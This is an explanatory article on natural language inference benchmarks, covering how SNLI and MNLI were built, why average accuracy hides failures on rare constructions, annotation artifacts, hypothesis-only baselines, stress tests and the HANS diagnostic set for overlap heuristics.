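# Average test accuracy and failures on rare syntactic constructions in natural language inference models

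## Natural language inference and what a test score averages

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives the pair one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Older papers call this task "recognising textual entailment". Some test sets merge contradiction and neutral into a single label, non-entailment.

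*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) pairs the photo caption *Two dogs are running through a field* with one example for each label. *There are animals outdoors* follows from the caption. *Some puppies are running to catch a stick* is neutral, because the dogs may or may not be puppies and there may or may not be a stick. *The pets are sitting on a couch* contradicts the caption, assuming that both sentences describe the same dogs at the same moment. Without such an assumption, in another of the paper's examples, a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific would be compatible with one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. In general, the labels record what an ordinary reader would conclude.

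Researchers use NLI to measure language understanding. Translation and question answering also depend on understanding, but they add other technical problems. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argued in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that NLI isolates the part that concerns meaning. Neural networks soon did very well on the standard tests, but a network with a high score may still label *The lawyer visited the doctor* as a consequence of *The doctor visited the lawyer*. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found this error in many training runs of one widely used model. Knowing where the test examples come from and how they enter the score helps explain how a high score can coexist with such a basic error.

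### Who wrote the examples

Neural networks need many labelled sentence pairs to learn the task. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), Bowman and colleagues showed about 2,500 paid crowd workers photo captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The labels came from these instructions, so nobody had to annotate the sentences afterwards. The method produced 570,152 pairs, with 550,152 for training, 10,000 for development (checking a model while building it) and 10,000 for the final test.

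Photo captions describe visible scenes in short sentences, so they leave out much of English. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Their Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI) has 392,702 training pairs and 20,000 test pairs. Half the test pairs come from the five genres in the training set (the "matched" test) and half from the other five (the "mismatched" test). Four more workers relabelled each development and test pair, and the majority of the five votes became the official label. Individual votes agreed with the official label 88.7% of the time. Both corpora remain in use, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluates large language models on their development sets.

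Given a prompt, a premise and three boxes to fill, the workers chose their own words and sentence structures. Bowman and colleagues observed that the hypotheses tended to be as short as possible, clustering at around seven words. The mix of constructions in the data therefore reflects what people write under those conditions.

The test pairs come from the same process as the training pairs. Williams and colleagues picked 2,000 of them at random from each genre. No premise appears in both training and test, but the prompts and the pool of writers are the same. McCoy, Min and Linzen call success on new examples of this sort in-distribution generalisation. The mismatched test differs from the training data less than its name suggests, because its premises come from different sources but its hypotheses were produced in the same way. The strongest model that Williams and colleagues tried scored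 72.3% on the matched test and 72.1% on the mismatched one.

### Fine-tuning and seeds

Most of the models in this line of research start from a network that has already learned from unlabelled text. The best-known is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained at Google on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. During this pretraining the network mainly learns to fill in words that the researchers have masked. (It also learns to tell whether one passage really follows another.)

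Fine-tuning then adapts the network to one task. For NLI, the researcher adds one new layer that turns BERT's numerical summary of a sentence pair into three scores, one for each label. The network processes the labelled pairs in small batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts all the weights, old and new, to make the correct labels more probable. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the training set. In 2018 the smaller version of BERT reached 84.6% on the matched MNLI test, and the larger version reached 86.7%.

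The new layer starts from random weights, and the training pairs are presented in random order. A seed is a number that fixes these choices, so running the same procedure with different seeds produces different models. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the larger BERT 2,100 times across four datasets, varying only the seeds. Starting weights and data order contributed about equally to the variation in scores. The amount of variation depended heavily on the dataset. The standard deviation was 6.9 percentage points on an entailment task with 2,500 training pairs, partly because some runs failed to learn the task at all, and 0.28 points on 67,000 examples from film reviews. MNLI is nearly six times larger than the film-review dataset, and its standard test scores are correspondingly steady.

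### Accuracy as a weighted average

Accuracy is the share of test examples that a model labels correctly. Suppose someone sorts the *N* examples of a test set into kinds, so that each example belongs to exactly one kind. Kind *k* has *N*ₖ examples, and the model gets *c*ₖ of them right. Then

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k c_k = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\cdot\frac{c_k}{N_k} = \sum_k p_k\,a_k ,$$

where *p*ₖ is the share of kind *k* in the test set and *a*ₖ is the accuracy on that kind. If *a*ₖ changes while everything else stays fixed, *A* changes by *p*ₖ times as much. And since *a*ₖ cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, no kind can move the total by more than its own share.

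Suppose one kind of sentence pair makes up 0.1% of the test set, or ten pairs in 10,000. A model that gets all ten wrong might score 84.0%, and an otherwise identical model that gets all ten right would score 84.1%. Readers would ignore a difference that small. An 84% score on 10,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.4 points, which is the uncertainty that comes from testing on a random sample of examples.

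The real shares can be even smaller. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counts the pairs in the MNLI training set in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. A crude rule that labels all such pairs "entailment" is right on 2,158 of them and wrong on 261. Those 261 exceptions are 0.07% of the training set, and at that rate a test set of 10,000 pairs contains six or seven. A model could therefore always follow the rule and lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

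Errors on common constructions change the average more than errors on rare ones. Comparatives and superlatives occur in 17% of MNLI development pairs, and the best model of Williams and colleagues scored about 69% on those pairs against 72% overall. This implies an accuracy of 72.6% on the remaining pairs, so closing the gap would raise the total by about 0.6 points. Failing on every pair with a comparative or superlative would lower it by nearly 12 points. A construction's weight in the average also depends on who built the test. Modal verbs such as *should* appear in under 1% of SNLI pairs and in 28% of MNLI pairs. Williams and colleagues gave the rarity of such phenomena in SNLI as a reason for building MNLI, calling them "rare enough to be irrelevant to task performance".

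The same arithmetic applies during training. The algorithm tries to reduce the average error over the training examples, so each kind again counts in proportion to its share. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen point out that if a shortcut works on nearly all of these examples, the training objective barely rewards the network for learning anything better. A rare kind thus has little weight both in training and in the test score that might have revealed the problem. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) conclude from their survey of the field, *Beyond Leaderboards*, that evaluation data from the training distribution is unsuitable for exposing such weaknesses. The remedy is to measure *a*ₖ directly, with a diagnostic set that consists of the kind in question. HANS, a collection of 30,000 template-made pairs, does this for word overlap and two related shortcuts.

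### What counts as rare

"Rare" here means rare in the labelled training data. Many of these constructions are ordinary English. *Effects of individual differences in text exposure on sentence comprehension* (Stoops and Montag, 2023) reports 10,533 passive sentences per million words of written text, or about one every 95 words, but only 404 per million in conversation. It also reports 2,068 relative clauses like *the teacher that the student met* per million words of writing. If BERT's pretraining text resembles this written sample, it contains about 35 million passives.

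Few labelled pairs have a construction that decides the answer and an easier cue that points the other way. A model learns nothing about passives from a passive premise if the hypothesis concerns something else, or if word overlap would have given the same label. The difficulty does not come from rare vocabulary. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS with verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in the relevant sentence patterns, and three linguists labelled a sample of the dataset with 97% accuracy.

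A model may fail on a construction because it never learned the construction or because it never learned that the construction bears on the task. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) found more support for the second explanation in BERT's case, since adding a few hundred training pairs of one type improved its accuracy on several others. Passives were probably an exception.

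### Rank correlation and three separate questions

Knowing that the average is insensitive to rare kinds does not tell us whether it predicts accuracy on them. Models with better averages might also be better on rare constructions, simply because both reflect a better grasp of English. The usual way to check is to rank a group of models on each test and compare the rankings. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, does this with a single number. For *n* models without ties,

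$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} ,$$

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of model *i*. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and values near 0 mean that one ranking says little about the other. Here are five invented models:

| Model | Standard test (%) | Rank | Diagnostic set (%) | Rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 84.6 | 1 | 31 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
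| W | 84.4 | 2 | 12 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| X | 84.2 | 3 | 55 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Y | 84.0 | 4 | 8 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Z | 83.8 | 5 | 40 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. Because ρ depends only on the models' order, the 0.2-point gap between V and W on the standard test has the same effect as their 19-point gap on the diagnostic set. A small group can also produce a large ρ by chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 14 give a ρ of at least 0.7. For a larger group, *SWE-ABS* (2026) compares rankings of 30 AI coding agents before and after the tests were tightened, and treats a ρ of 0.79 as a sign of substantial instability.

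In the invented scores, accuracy on the rare cases is low, with a mean of 29%, where guessing between two labels would give 50%. It varies widely between models, from 8% to 55%, and average test accuracy does not predict it in this group.

Each answer could change while the others stayed the same. Reassigning the five diagnostic scores so that V gets 55%, W gets 40%, and so on down leaves the mean and range unchanged but makes ρ equal to 1. If the scores instead all fell between 28% and 30%, the mean would still be low and the scores would barely vary, but ρ could take any value because it would depend on differences too small to matter.

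A low diagnostic score across all models shows that high test accuracy does not guarantee the ability being tested. It leaves open whether a model with higher average accuracy is likely to do better on rare constructions than one with lower accuracy. The answer may differ between runs that vary only in their seed and models that vary in size or design. Discussions of NLI often confuse whether accuracy guarantees an ability with whether it predicts one, typically by citing a low diagnostic score as proof that test accuracy predicts nothing.

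Researchers routinely choose among models by their standard test score. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) point out that this practice assumes the score correlates with general ability. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports a rank correlation of 0.07 between MNLI and HANS accuracy across 100 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds.

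## Words and word combinations that give the label away

Some words in a hypothesis strongly hint at its label, and a model that learns them can score well on a standard test without comparing the hypothesis with the premise. These hints come from how people wrote the data. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) suggests that crowd workers fell into habits that let them write hypotheses quickly.

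One SNLI premise is *A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock*. The entailed hypothesis, *There are at least three people on a loading dock*, leaves out everyone's sex and gives a less exact number. The neutral hypothesis, *A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family*, adds a motive. The contradiction, *A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks*, adds a negation.

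Contradictory hypotheses often contain *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*. They also often contain *sleeping*, because a sleeping person cannot be doing whatever the caption describes, and *cat*, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Entailed hypotheses tend to contain general words such as *animal*, *instrument* and *outdoors*. Neutral ones have adjectives like *tall* and *sad*, superlatives, and reasons introduced by *because*. Length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

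The workers may have picked up some of these patterns from their instructions, which included the example of the two dogs in a field. The example's entailed sentence contains both *animals* and *outdoors*, and its neutral sentence ends with a purpose, *to catch a stick*.

The labels are correct. For example, *Nobody is in a pool* contradicts a caption about a boy in a pool. But if *nobody* almost never occurs with another label, a network can learn to predict contradiction from that word without using the caption.

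### Measuring how strongly a word points to a label

To find such words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each class, meaning each of the three labels:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word},\text{class}) = \log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{class})}{p(\text{word},\cdot)\,p(\cdot,\text{class})}$$

The numerator is the probability of finding the word and the class together. The denominator is what that probability would be if the two were unrelated. Dividing the numerator by *p*(word, ·) gives the share of the word's occurrences that belong to the class, so PMI compares that share with the share of the class in the whole dataset. PMI is zero if the word does not change the probability of the class and positive if the word makes the class more likely.

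Román Jaimes's December 2025 study, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, reports counts for pairs of adjacent words, which work in the same way. In the SNLI training data, *is sleeping* occurs 3,737 times, 86% of them in contradictions. Contradictions make up a third of the data, so the PMI is log(0.86 / 0.333), or 0.95 with natural logarithms. The table repeats the calculation for two other pairs and an invented pair that occurs only once.

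| Word pair | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI | PMI with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *nobody is* | 1,784 | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| *is sleeping* | 3,737 | 86% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| *in the* | 33,127 | 42% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| invented pair | 1 | 100% | 1.10 | 0.01 |

Without smoothing, the invented pair ties with *nobody is* for the highest possible value, although a single occurrence proves nothing. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the raw counts. This changes the invented pair's one contradiction out of one occurrence to 101 out of 301, which is almost exactly a third. Román Jaimes instead multiplies the PMI by the logarithm of the pair's frequency.

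Even the strongest cues are uncommon. None of the five words most typical of contradictions occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictions in SNLI, or 7.6% of those in MNLI. A model that used only one of these words would gain little accuracy, so the cues matter only if a model uses many of them.

### Accuracy without the premise

The hypothesis-only test measures how well all the cues together predict the label. Researchers train a classifier on labeled hypotheses without their premises, then test it on new hypotheses, also without premises. If the hypotheses contained no cues, the classifier could do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is correct about a third of the time on SNLI and MNLI.

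Gururangan and colleagues ran the test with fastText, a simple program that uses only the words and pairs of adjacent words in a text. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched test and 52.3% on the mismatched one. Also in 2018, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI with a neural network (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*). They suggest that MNLI's range of genres may have weakened the cues.

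These figures are old, but the datasets have not changed and newer networks learn to use the same hints. Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained network comparable to BERT, on SNLI. It scored 89.4% with the premise and 61.6% without it. He argues that 61.6% is the proper baseline for SNLI. By that measure, the full model gains 28 points from seeing the premise, rather than the 56 it seems to gain when compared with guessing.

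A high hypothesis-only score shows that cues are available. It is harder to establish whether a model that can also see the premise still depends on them. Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" examples, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and "hard" examples, which it had labelled incorrectly. They tested three models that read both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On the matched MNLI test, it scored 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part.

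A model that reproduced fastText's answers would get every hard example wrong, so these models must have used the premise much of the time. The gap of more than 20 points still suggests that they did better when the cues agreed with the label. Part of the gap may exist because hypotheses with misleading words are also harder to judge for other reasons.

Some hypotheses can be judged from general knowledge, so success without a premise is not always a sign of flawed data. Poliak and colleagues tested classifiers without premises on ten datasets and did better than always guessing the most common label on six. On one of the six, which concerns the properties of participants in events, their classifier reached 86.6% without the premise, while the best published result with it was 80.6%. Many hypotheses in that dataset resemble *Experts were sentient* or *The campaign was sentient*, which anyone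 can judge without a premise. In another dataset, bad grammar hinted at the label because automatic word replacement had left many of the non-entailed sentences ungrammatical.

Even when a model scores near chance on partial input, the data can contain cues that the test misses, as Schlegel and colleagues point out. Word overlap is an obvious candidate, because counting the words two sentences share requires seeing both.

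### Swapping one word

Another approach is to build new pairs whose sentences differ in only a single word or short noun phrase. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) did this in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, making hypotheses by changing premises from the SNLI training data. *The man is holding a saxophone* became *The man is holding an electric guitar*, a contradiction. Replacing a word with a synonym or a more general term gave an entailment, as when *very sad* became *very unhappy*.

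All the replacement words occur in SNLI, so no model could fail merely because a word was new. The researchers discarded a hypothesis if the replacement word formed a word pair that was rare in Wikipedia, to avoid nonsense such as replacing *Jordan* with *Syria* in a sentence about Michael Jordan. Three crowd workers then checked each remaining example. The final set has 8,193 sentence pairs. Estimated human accuracy is 94.1% on this set, compared with 87.7% on the SNLI test set.

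Three neural models trained on SNLI did much worse on the new pairs. Accuracy fell from 87.9% to 65.6% for the strongest, ESIM, which matches words between the two sentences, and from 84.7% to 51.9% for the weakest. Adding MNLI to the training data raised ESIM's accuracy on the new pairs to 74.9%. KIM, a related model that also used WordNet, a hand-built database of relations between words, scored 83.5%.

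These totals need care, because 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4% and beat all of these models. Glockner and colleagues themselves warn against using the set as a main test of NLI. The breakdown by word pair is more informative. For the contradictions, they counted how often the original word had occurred in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis of a contradictory training pair. ESIM's accuracy rose steeply with that count:

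| Contradictory training pairs with the same two words | ESIM accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

ESIM got 96.1% of colour pairs such as *red* and *blue* right, but only 3.3% of planet pairs such as *Mars* and *Venus*. In both cases a thing that is one cannot be the other, but SNLI seldom mentions planets. ESIM had apparently learned many particular word combinations and much less about the general relation. Its 99.7% on synonyms is weak evidence to the contrary, because answering "entailment" whenever two sentences look nearly identical would give the same result.

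Pretraining largely closed this gap. Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, report 95.8% for BERT on the word-swap set and 91.0% on the SNLI test. BERT could not have scored 95.8% by always answering "contradiction"; it must have got at least about two thirds of the other pairs right. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) gives similar figures, 92.2% for the smaller BERT and 94.2% for the larger one, and credits pretraining on a large and varied body of text. That explanation fits ESIM's pattern of errors, since a network pretrained on billions of words has processed "Mars" and "Venus" many times, even if its labelled examples never mention them.

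The improvement did not extend to every kind of inference. Richardson and colleagues also generated simple logic problems, such as one in which *Dave has only visited Israel* entails that Dave didn't visit Russia. BERT scored only 47.3% on these problems but mastered them after a few minutes of further fine-tuning on similar sentences.

### Adding words that change nothing

A tester can also add words that should not affect the answer, instead of replacing a word. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) first studied 100 errors that one of the best MNLI models of the time had made on the matched development set. They attributed 29% of the errors to word overlap and 13% to negation, and found no obvious cause for 26%.

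They then built tests for the likely causes. Three of the tests, the "distraction tests", rely on the fact that adding a statement that is always true to a sentence does not change what follows from it. Attaching *and true is true* to either sentence of a pair therefore leaves the label unchanged. The table gives the accuracy of the two best of the six models tested, called NB and CH in the paper. Both are recurrent networks without BERT-style pretraining.

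| Test | Words added | What changes | NB | CH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MNLI pairs | none | nothing | 74.2% | 73.7% |
| Word overlap | *and true is true*, after the hypothesis | a smaller share of the hypothesis occurs in the premise | 47.2% | 58.3% |
| Negation | *and false is not true*, after the hypothesis | the hypothesis contains *not* | 39.5% | 52.4% |
| Length mismatch | *and true is true*, five times, after the premise | the premise is much longer | 48.2% | 63.7% |

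On the overlap test, the models wrongly answered "neutral" much more often. These answers made up 33% of CH's errors on the original pairs and 85% on the altered ones. The models apparently treated shared words as a sign of entailment and defaulted to "neutral" when the hypothesis contained words missing from the premise.

The negation test isolated the effect of negation less well. If *not* had misled the models, they should have wrongly answered "contradiction" more often. Naik and colleagues found no increase in that error, but again found more wrong "neutral" answers. The added phrase also contains *false*, *is* and *true*, which reduce the word overlap, and this seems to have mattered more than the negation.

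Models may also do worse on these tests because the added text is unfamiliar. Annotators' labels still matched the official ones on 91% of the overlap examples they checked and 85% of the length examples, but the models had never seen such phrases in training. When Naik and colleagues added examples with *and false is not true* to the training data, a simple recurrent network improved from 51.4% to 68.9% on the negation test. Accuracy fell back to 49.0% when the test used *green is not red* instead, so the network had learned to ignore one phrase but not irrelevant additions in general.

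The "competence tests" are closer to the word swaps, because the new words do change the meaning. One replaces a word with its opposite, turning *I love the Cinderella story* into *I hate the Cinderella story*. The best model scored 36.4%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and on average 86% of the errors were wrong "entailment" answers. Two simple baseline models scored below 14% on this test but averaged 67% on the ordinary MNLI pairs that contain opposites. Naik and colleagues suggest that cues in the ordinary pairs may have helped these two models. Familiarity mattered here too, since 90% of the pairs of opposites that both the best and the worst model recognised had occurred in contradictions in the training data, against 57% of those that both missed. A second competence test changes quantities, and no model did better than chance on it. The remaining test, for "noise", introduces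 spelling errors.

### Cues in data written by language models

Researchers now often have language models write examples in place of crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral almost the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of the training premises. BERT classifiers trained on the hypotheses alone reached 72% accuracy on the human-written data and between 86% and 96% on the model-written data.

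The difference arises because the models' sentences were more repetitive, not because their labels were bad. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the crowd workers' labels. GPT-4 used the phrase *swimming in a pool* more than 10,000 times, mostly to contradict a caption about some other activity, and Mistral used *sitting on a bench* about as often. Ten well-chosen words were enough to label over 60% of the hypotheses from each language model. On the human-written data, ten words did little better than always choosing the most common label.

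Many of the cues were the same as in human-written hypotheses, including *outdoors* for entailment and *sleeping* for contradiction. A BERT classifier trained on human-written hypotheses correctly labeled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses without seeing the premises, a higher share than for new human-written hypotheses. The models also seem to have copied from the instructions, as the crowd workers may have done. Llama-2's typical neutral words included *someone* and *catch*, which both appear in the prompt's neutral example.

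All three of these models date from 2023, but the newer GPT-5.2 had a similar problem when Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (*SEA-NLI*, 2026) used it to write a test about Southeast Asian culture. In one example, buying a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall contradicts buying a bedding item, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian. In a pilot set of 2,400 pairs, frequent words were again associated with particular labels. They changed the prompt to forbid contradictions made by simply adding *not*, hedges such as *might* in neutral hypotheses, and high word overlap in entailed ones. The three hypotheses for a premise could differ in length by at most four words.

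They then filtered the results with a simple word-based classifier and DeBERTa-v3, a strong pretrained NLI model. They kept the examples that both models got wrong and had GPT-5.2 rewrite the rest, for up to four rounds. Only 2% of the candidates passed the first round. Examples that passed without rewriting became the "normal" set, and rewritten ones became the "hard" set. Human annotators reviewed the final examples and changed 8.9% of the labels.

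Filtering can create new cues while it removes old ones. Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting every contradiction containing *no* would make the word a sign that the label is not contradiction. Sentence length in SEA-NLI is another example. Chomphooyod and colleagues tried a rule that labels the longest hypotheses "entailment", the middle ones "contradiction" and the shortest "neutral". Its weighted F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 51.0 on the unfiltered data and 39.0 on the normal set, but 54.0 on the hard set. They attribute the higher score to the hard set's surplus of entailments.

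The SEA-NLI paper also reports hypothesis-only scores of 21 to 29, below the 33 expected from guessing, as evidence that the data are robust. But the scores come from two large language models that were given the hypotheses without any training on SEA-NLI. These models had no opportunity to learn the dataset's own cues, so their low scores are weaker evidence than low scores from a classifier trained on the hypotheses would be. On a balanced set, answering "neutral" every time would give a weighted F1 of about 17, whatever cues the sentences contained.

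Filtering made word overlap a weaker cue to the label but did not eliminate it. A rule that labels pairs with the highest overlap as entailment, those in the middle as contradiction and those with the lowest as neutral scored 57.0 on the unfiltered data, 54.1 on the normal set and 39.7 on the hard set. Entailment pairs still had the highest overlap after filtering. On average, 41% of the distinct words in these pairs appeared in both sentences, compared with 34% for contradiction pairs and 30% for neutral pairs.

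## Three syntactic heuristics and the HANS diagnostic set

Word overlap depends on both sentences, unlike cues such as *nobody* or *sleeping*. McCoy and colleagues introduced HANS in 2019 to test whether NLI models rely on word overlap instead of sentence structure. They described three heuristics, rules that give the right label on most training examples but are not valid inference. All three predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, but they differ in how much of the premise's order and structure the hypothesis has to keep.

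### The three heuristics and how they nest

The lexical overlap heuristic is the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis that uses only words from the premise, in any order. It gives the right label when the premise is *The lawyer was advised by the actor* and the hypothesis is *The actor advised the lawyer*, but the wrong one when the premise is *The doctors visited the lawyer* and the hypothesis is *The lawyer visited the doctors*.

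The subsequence heuristic is the assumption that a premise entails every unbroken stretch of words inside it. *Angry tourists helped the lawyer* entails *Tourists helped the lawyer*, as this assumption implies, but *The senator near the lawyer danced* does not entail *The lawyer danced*, because it was the senator who danced.

The constituent heuristic assumes that a premise entails every constituent it contains. A constituent is a complete grammatical unit, such as a phrase or clause, that forms a whole branch of the sentence's syntax tree. In the earlier sentence about the senator, *the lawyer danced* is not a constituent, because *the lawyer* belongs to the phrase *near the lawyer*. In *Before the actor slept, the senator ran*, the clause *the actor slept* is a constituent, and the sentence entails it. When *If* replaces *Before*, the clause is still a constituent, but the sentence no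 longer entails it.

Every constituent is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and every unbroken stretch consists of the premise's words. So if *C*, *S* and *L* are the sets of sentence pairs to which the constituent, subsequence and lexical overlap heuristics apply, then

$$C \subset S \subset L .$$

A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic therefore makes every mistake that the other two would cause, while one that follows only the constituent heuristic could still reject *The lawyer danced*.

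McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs in each set. Their counts are cumulative, so subtraction gives the number of pairs in each layer:

| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral or contradiction | Share of entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constituent of the premise | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% |
| An unbroken stretch but not a constituent | 270 | 14 | 95.1% |
| Only words from the premise, but not an unbroken stretch | 884 | 189 | 82.4% |
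| All pairs with full overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% |

### Why training rewards them

About a third of all MNLI pairs are entailments, but among pairs with full overlap the share is 89%. A network that learns to answer "entailment" for these pairs lowers its training error.

The exceptions are scarce because of how crowd workers write. *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (McCoy and Linzen, 2018), a pilot study for HANS, discusses pairs such as *Alice believes Mary is lying* and *Alice believes Mary*. McCoy and Linzen thought an untrained worker who needed a false sentence would be very unlikely to write one like the second. Adding a *not* or changing a detail is much easier. Because MNLI covers several genres, McCoy and colleagues attribute the scarcity to crowdsourcing itself and expect other crowdsourced datasets to have the same gap.

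In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with *I don't care* and *I care*. A model can account for these by answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis drops a negation, and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else. In one of the other 128 pairs, the premise is *A subcategory of accuracy is consistency* and the hypothesis is that accuracy is a subcategory of consistency. In another, the premise is that Enron executives "were free to exercise their stock options" and the hypothesis is that they were free to exercise.

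The pilot study gives some evidence that models learn the negation rule. McCoy and Linzen tested five recurrent networks on 88 pairs like the one about Alice, built around the verbs *heard*, *believed*, *felt* and *claimed*. The networks scored between 3% and 24%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of their correct answers came on premises with an irrelevant negation, such as *They heard the tapes are of no importance*, paired with *They heard the tapes*. When McCoy and Linzen deleted the negation words, no network scored above 3%. The network with the lowest MNLI accuracy, 61%, had the highest score on the original pairs, so without the deletion test it would have seemed to handle sentence structure best.

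With so few exceptions, a model that always follows the overlap heuristic loses less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on a standard test, and about half that if it also learns the negation rule. Other papers report more exceptions. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found 727 in the MNLI training set, and *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) found 782 in just part of it. The counts probably differ because of details such as the treatment of punctuation and capital letters. But even 782 exceptions would lower a model's accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

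Such small numbers raise a puzzle. Pairs with full overlap, exceptions included, make up only 0.6% of the training set, so a rule about them alone would earn a network very little. The likely answer is that networks learn a more gradual association, in which more overlap makes entailment more probable, and that full overlap is its extreme case. Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs, which they grouped by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise:

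| Share of words in the premise | Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80–99% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 60–79% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| 40–59% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| 20–39% | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| 1–19% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| 0% | 61.6% | 95.2% |

As overlap falls, BERT misses more of the entailed pairs, so overlap seems to affect its answers over nearly the whole range. Its performance on non-entailed pairs collapses only at full overlap. When the hypothesis contains even one new word, that word often makes the pair non-entailed, as when *Two men in wheelchairs* becomes *Two women in wheelchairs*, and BERT detects such swaps well. Without a new word, only the arrangement of the words can distinguish the two sentences. The 13.3% may be somewhat too low, since Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI contains wrong labels, especially in unusual groups like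 this one.

### The construction of HANS

Standard tests contain too few exceptions to these heuristics to measure how models handle them, so McCoy and colleagues generated their own examples. For each heuristic, they wrote ten sentence templates, called subcases. The heuristic gives the right label for five of them and the wrong label for the other five. One template has the form "The *noun* near the *noun* *verb*". Some templates have several versions. For example, a relative clause may follow either the subject or the object. A program filled each template with 1,000 different combinations of words, which makes 10,000 pairs for each heuristic and 30,000 in all.

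A constituent also counts as a subsequence and as a case of lexical overlap, which could have made the results hard to interpret. McCoy and colleagues therefore kept the three groups of examples separate. In the lexical overlap group, the hypothesis is never an unbroken stretch of the premise, and in the subsequence group, it is never a constituent.

HANS uses a controlled vocabulary so that models neither succeed nor fail for irrelevant reasons. A model could reject *The book read the student* because books do not read, so HANS mostly uses people and actions that are plausible in any combination, such as a judge calling a lawyer or a lawyer calling a judge. Each verb also had to appear in MNLI at least 50 times in the relevant sentence patterns, so that models would not fail merely because a pattern was unfamiliar. A model whose training data contained *believe* only in sentences like *I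 believed the man* might have little basis for interpreting *The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer*, where a whole clause follows the verb.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the difference between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. Given *The actor was helped by the judge*, the hypothesis *The actor helped the judge* could be neutral, since the actor may have helped in return, or a contradiction, since most readers would assume that the help went one way. Models trained on MNLI still give three scores, so McCoy and colleagues took the highest-scoring label and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment.

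Choosing the highest-scoring label before merging neutral and contradiction into non-entailment could affect the results. A model that gives entailment 40%, neutral 35% and contradiction 25% is counted as predicting entailment, even though the other two labels total 60%. But the models nearly always gave one label more than half of the probability, so adding the neutral and contradiction scores changed little. Merging the two labels before training did not help much either.

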